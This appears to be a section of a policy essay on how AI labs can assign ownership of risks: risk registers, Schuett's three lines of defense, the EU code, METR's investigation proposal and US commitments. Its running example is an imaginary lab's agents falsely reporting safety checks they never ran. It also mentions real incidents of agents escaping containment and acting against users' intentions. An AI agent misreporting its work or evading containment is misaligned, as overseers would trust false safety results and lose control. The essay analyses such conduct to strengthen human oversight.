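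### A register with named owners

A risk register is a list of risks, usually with an assessment of each and the name of the person responsible. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, mentions registers as a typical part of how managers report to a board. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind don't appear to have published one that names an owner for each risk. An entry for the imaginary lab might look like this:

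| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | Agents report checks they didn't run |
| Owner | Head of agent training |
| How it could cause harm | Staff trust a false safety result and release a dangerous model |
| Measurement | Compare 2,000 summaries from each model with the agents' logs |
| When the owner must act | More than 10 false summaries in the sample |
| What the owner can do | Stop agents from running safety tests |
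| Next review | Before the next model's release |

This entry would have had about a 92% chance of catching the third model, whose sample would contain 16 false summaries on average. It also specifies in advance what the owner may do, so nobody has to argue about that a week before a launch.

But someone has to add each risk to the list, and the engineer who sees a few odd summaries may never think of them as a risk. A lab could reduce this problem by making one person responsible for every risk that isn't yet on the list. OpenAI's Preparedness team had roughly that duty in 2023. The job is hard to evaluate, because a year with no new entries could mean that there was nothing to find or that nobody looked.

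Registers also go out of date, especially where managers change jobs as often as OpenAI's heads of Preparedness did. A long list can leave each risk with very little attention. For example, a manager who owns ten entries and has an hour a week for them can give each one an average of six minutes.

### Three lines of defense

Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposed that AI companies adopt the "three lines of defense", a model common in banking. Under this model, the managers who run research and products are responsible for the risks their work creates. Separate risk and compliance staff help those managers and challenge their decisions. Internal auditors check the work of both groups and report directly to the board.

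Schuett describes three ways a gap can arise. Nobody may be responsible for a risk, which he thinks could happen with diffuse risks. Two teams may each assume that the other is handling the risk. Or the responsible person may lack the expertise, information or time to handle it.

The model gives the false summaries a default owner, because the research lead who trains the agents is responsible for how they behave, whether or not the behavior fits a category. Risk staff could ask that person for the rate of false summaries in each generation. An auditor could find the gap without knowing about the summaries, by asking who tracks honesty across generations and learning that nobody does. This is probably the model's biggest advantage over a committee that waits for reports.

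The default works less well for gradual disempowerment. That harm comes from what thousands of customers hand over to AI, so no research lead is an obvious owner. An auditor could still report that nobody at the company owns the problem, but the board would then have to decide how much of it the company is responsible for.

Managers can stop their own projects, and the board can overrule them or replace the chief executive. Auditors can't stop anything, so if a research lead disagrees with an auditor about the summaries, the agents may keep working until the board considers the matter.

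Many companies use the model, but there is little evidence that it reduces risk. In a 2021 survey that Schuett cites, 96% of financial institutions in Austria, Germany and Switzerland had adopted it, but he found no high-quality study of whether the whole model works. The evidence for internal audit alone is somewhat better. A survey involving 37 heads of audit at multinational companies in Germany compared audited with unaudited business units and found that managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk. However, the sample was small, and managers may perceive less risk simply because their unit passed an audit.

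Companies that used the model have still had scandals, although Schuett points out that they may have implemented it badly. He also doubts that results from other industries would apply directly to AI companies, which do more research and create a broader range of risks. He acknowledges that his case for the model therefore relies mostly on plausibility.

The model also depends on managers being open with risk staff, who may not realize that they see only what managers choose to show them. At the imaginary lab, the research lead might share the release test results, which are all good, and never mention the summaries. Risk staff who work too closely with the people they oversee may also come to share their appetite for risk. This is a reasonable worry at OpenAI because it put research and safety under one executive, although risk staff are part of management in the standard model too.

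Schuett argued against giving the oversight role to technical safety teams because they rarely saw themselves as responsible for managing risk. This may be less true now that safety researchers at several labs write risk reports. But a researcher who is good at explaining why an agent invents checks may still have little interest in repeatedly asking ten managers for their figures.

### What the EU code requires

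The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice contains something close to the three lines model. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter commit to defining who is responsible for systemic risks at every level of the organization. The code separates four jobs:

- **Oversight** belongs to the board or a similar body.
- **Ownership** belongs to executives who run the work that creates the risk, such as research or product development.
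- **Support and monitoring** belongs to an executive who doesn't run that work.
- **Assurance**, meaning an independent check on whether the other arrangements are adequate, belongs to internal audit or an equivalent.

Signatories must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. A rule like that might have helped OpenAI's Superalignment team.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework assigns responsibility to companies and boards. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with California's law, and OpenAI Ireland Limited for complying with the EU code. OpenAI Ireland's board oversees systemic risk for EU purposes. For more detail, the framework refers readers to the part of the Preparedness Framework that describes the Safety Advisory Group.

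Readers can therefore tell which board has oversight, but not which executive owns the risk of loss of control or who monitors that executive. OpenAI describes the document as a public summary of its safety and security framework for the EU, so the full version may name these people.

OpenAI is more specific about who can propose changes to the framework. They include the Safety Advisory Group, the general counsel, the chief information security officer and the head of Preparedness, a post that OpenAI doesn't appear to have filled since July 2026. OpenAI's legal staff oversee the process and help decide which changes are necessary. Lawyers are well placed to notice a new law but much less likely to notice a slow change in how agents report their work.

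OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update its EU risk reports on its most capable models. It doesn't consider an update necessary if a model is "similarly safe or safer". Staff could miss a slow trend if they compare each model only with the one before. An increase from 2 false summaries per 1,000 to 4 might count as similar, but three such doublings would make the rate eight times as high.

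### METR's proposal for investigations

A week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in, METR published a proposal for how outside researchers could investigate such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants companies to keep a systematic log of cases in which agents misbehave. Independent researchers would lead the investigations of the most serious cases, or at least review those investigations in depth.

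Investigators would first establish what happened, including which models took part, what safeguards were active and how the agents' reasoning changed. They would ask whether the agents deceived people, colluded, or would have done something worse in other circumstances. Then they would look for the cause, asking whether particular training runs reinforced the behavior and whether it appeared suddenly. They would also assess whether the company's planned remedy would reliably fix it.

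To answer these questions, investigators would need to run the models, read complete transcripts, interview employees and search the training data for similar behavior. METR also suggests removing parts of the training data to see how that changes the model. This list is useful because regulators have been vague about what an investigation involves. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) pointed out that a draft of the EU code called for root cause analysis although the EU hadn't yet described how to do it.

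METR's questions are mostly about models. They would help explain why an agent invents a check, but would be less useful for explaining why three teams knew of the problem and none took it on. Since investigators would already be interviewing employees, they could also ask who had heard about the problem, whom those people told and who was supposed to act.

No single false summary would be serious enough to justify an investigation that METR expects could take weeks or months. The log would probably help more. If the imaginary lab recorded every false summary and the model responsible, anyone who compared the totals would see the trend. METR has shown that collecting such cases is feasible. Its May 2026 report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, some of which involved made-up results.

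METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) came from a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared internal models and non-public information. In a progress report, METR (2026) argued that periodic assessments of a whole company are much more promising for misalignment than assessments of one model at release. This seems right for risks that develop slowly, because investigators who return every few months can compare what they find. But METR can't order a company to stop anything. The participating companies had no right to approve the industry-wide report before publication, though METR cautioned in it that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

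Deep access also creates a security risk, because people who want a lab's secrets can try to steal them from the investigators. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key it used for public models and had later probed its systems. It believes they didn't reach any sensitive information.

### Investigators with legal powers

A government could require a company to cooperate with an investigation, while METR needs the company's permission. Common Dreams quoted two experts, Arnold and Llerena, who said that no US agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the Hugging Face incident. As far as they knew, everyone who had examined it did so with OpenAI's consent. They want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony and work with organizations like METR.

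Members of Congress have also asked questions. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) wrote to OpenAI in September 2026, giving it about two weeks to list every incident in which its agents had escaped containment and to say whether it had restricted what METR and Redwood Research could see. Such a letter puts public pressure on a company but doesn't by itself require it to answer.

Lawmakers have also proposed stronger powers. In July, Reuters (2026) reported on one bill that would let federal authorities halt AI models and another that would require security audits by firms or individuals accredited by the Commerce Department. A regulator that could halt a model would have more authority over a lab than the lab's own safety staff do. But it would probably never hear about the false summaries unless companies had to report worrying trends as well as incidents.

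### The commitments of December 2026

The US government has so far relied on voluntary promises. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with President Trump in September 2026. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) lists four layers in the accord: controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. This structure resembles the three lines model, although the auditors come from outside.

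On December 3, the White House announced dates for these commitments. By December 31, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027. Companies will also "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by that date to review compliance, The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports.

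The deadlines are soon, but the companies have committed to fairly little. Their promises are voluntary, and the auditors have no date by which they must finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). OpenAI and Anthropic have had safety teams for years, so forming one may require nothing new of them. The government's AI task force was sterner in October, when it told labs to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

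The technical controls are partly meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", which is a sensible response to the break-ins of 2026. But an auditor who checked only for that could approve the imaginary lab's test environments without comparing a single summary with a log. The promise to monitor "model safety" is broader, so whether auditors make that comparison will depend largely on what each company asks them to examine.

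Schuett warned that outside auditors may lack context, that companies may not want to show them sensitive research, and that an audit usually covers only one point in time. He recommended using outside auditors alongside internal ones, who know the company and stay there. An outside auditor could still be very useful in a short visit by asking for a list of the company's risks, the owner of each, and the last decision each owner changed.

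### What these arrangements cost

A lab that adopted all four arrangements could have a committee, an owner, a risk officer, an auditor and an outside investigator who all know about the false summaries. Each might assume another is dealing with them. Schuett quotes an old complaint about the three lines model, that "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". He advises against splitting final responsibility among several executives, because that can dilute it. But he also thinks companies facing catastrophic risks should accept some duplicated work to avoid gaps. A company can follow both recommendations if several people can investigate a risk while one is responsible for the outcome.

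Adding reviewers also slows decisions. If the lab waits two weeks for a committee to discuss the false summaries, its agents will produce another 1,120 of them. The owner could instead act on the first day by stopping agents from running safety tests, and explain the decision afterwards. People would then have to run those tests or postpone them, possibly for no benefit, since many worrying trends turn out to be harmless. Restricting one use of the agents until someone has checked the logs seems a reasonable compromise.

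Ownership that exists only on paper may be the most harmful of these costs, because people can stop looking for an owner once they see a name in a register. Someone who owns the problem of false summaries can at least count them and try to stop them. A lab could appoint a head of gradual disempowerment, but that person would have little to count or stop. A narrower job would be more credible, such as publishing data on which decisions customers hand over to AI, in a form that a national statistics office could combine with data from other labs.
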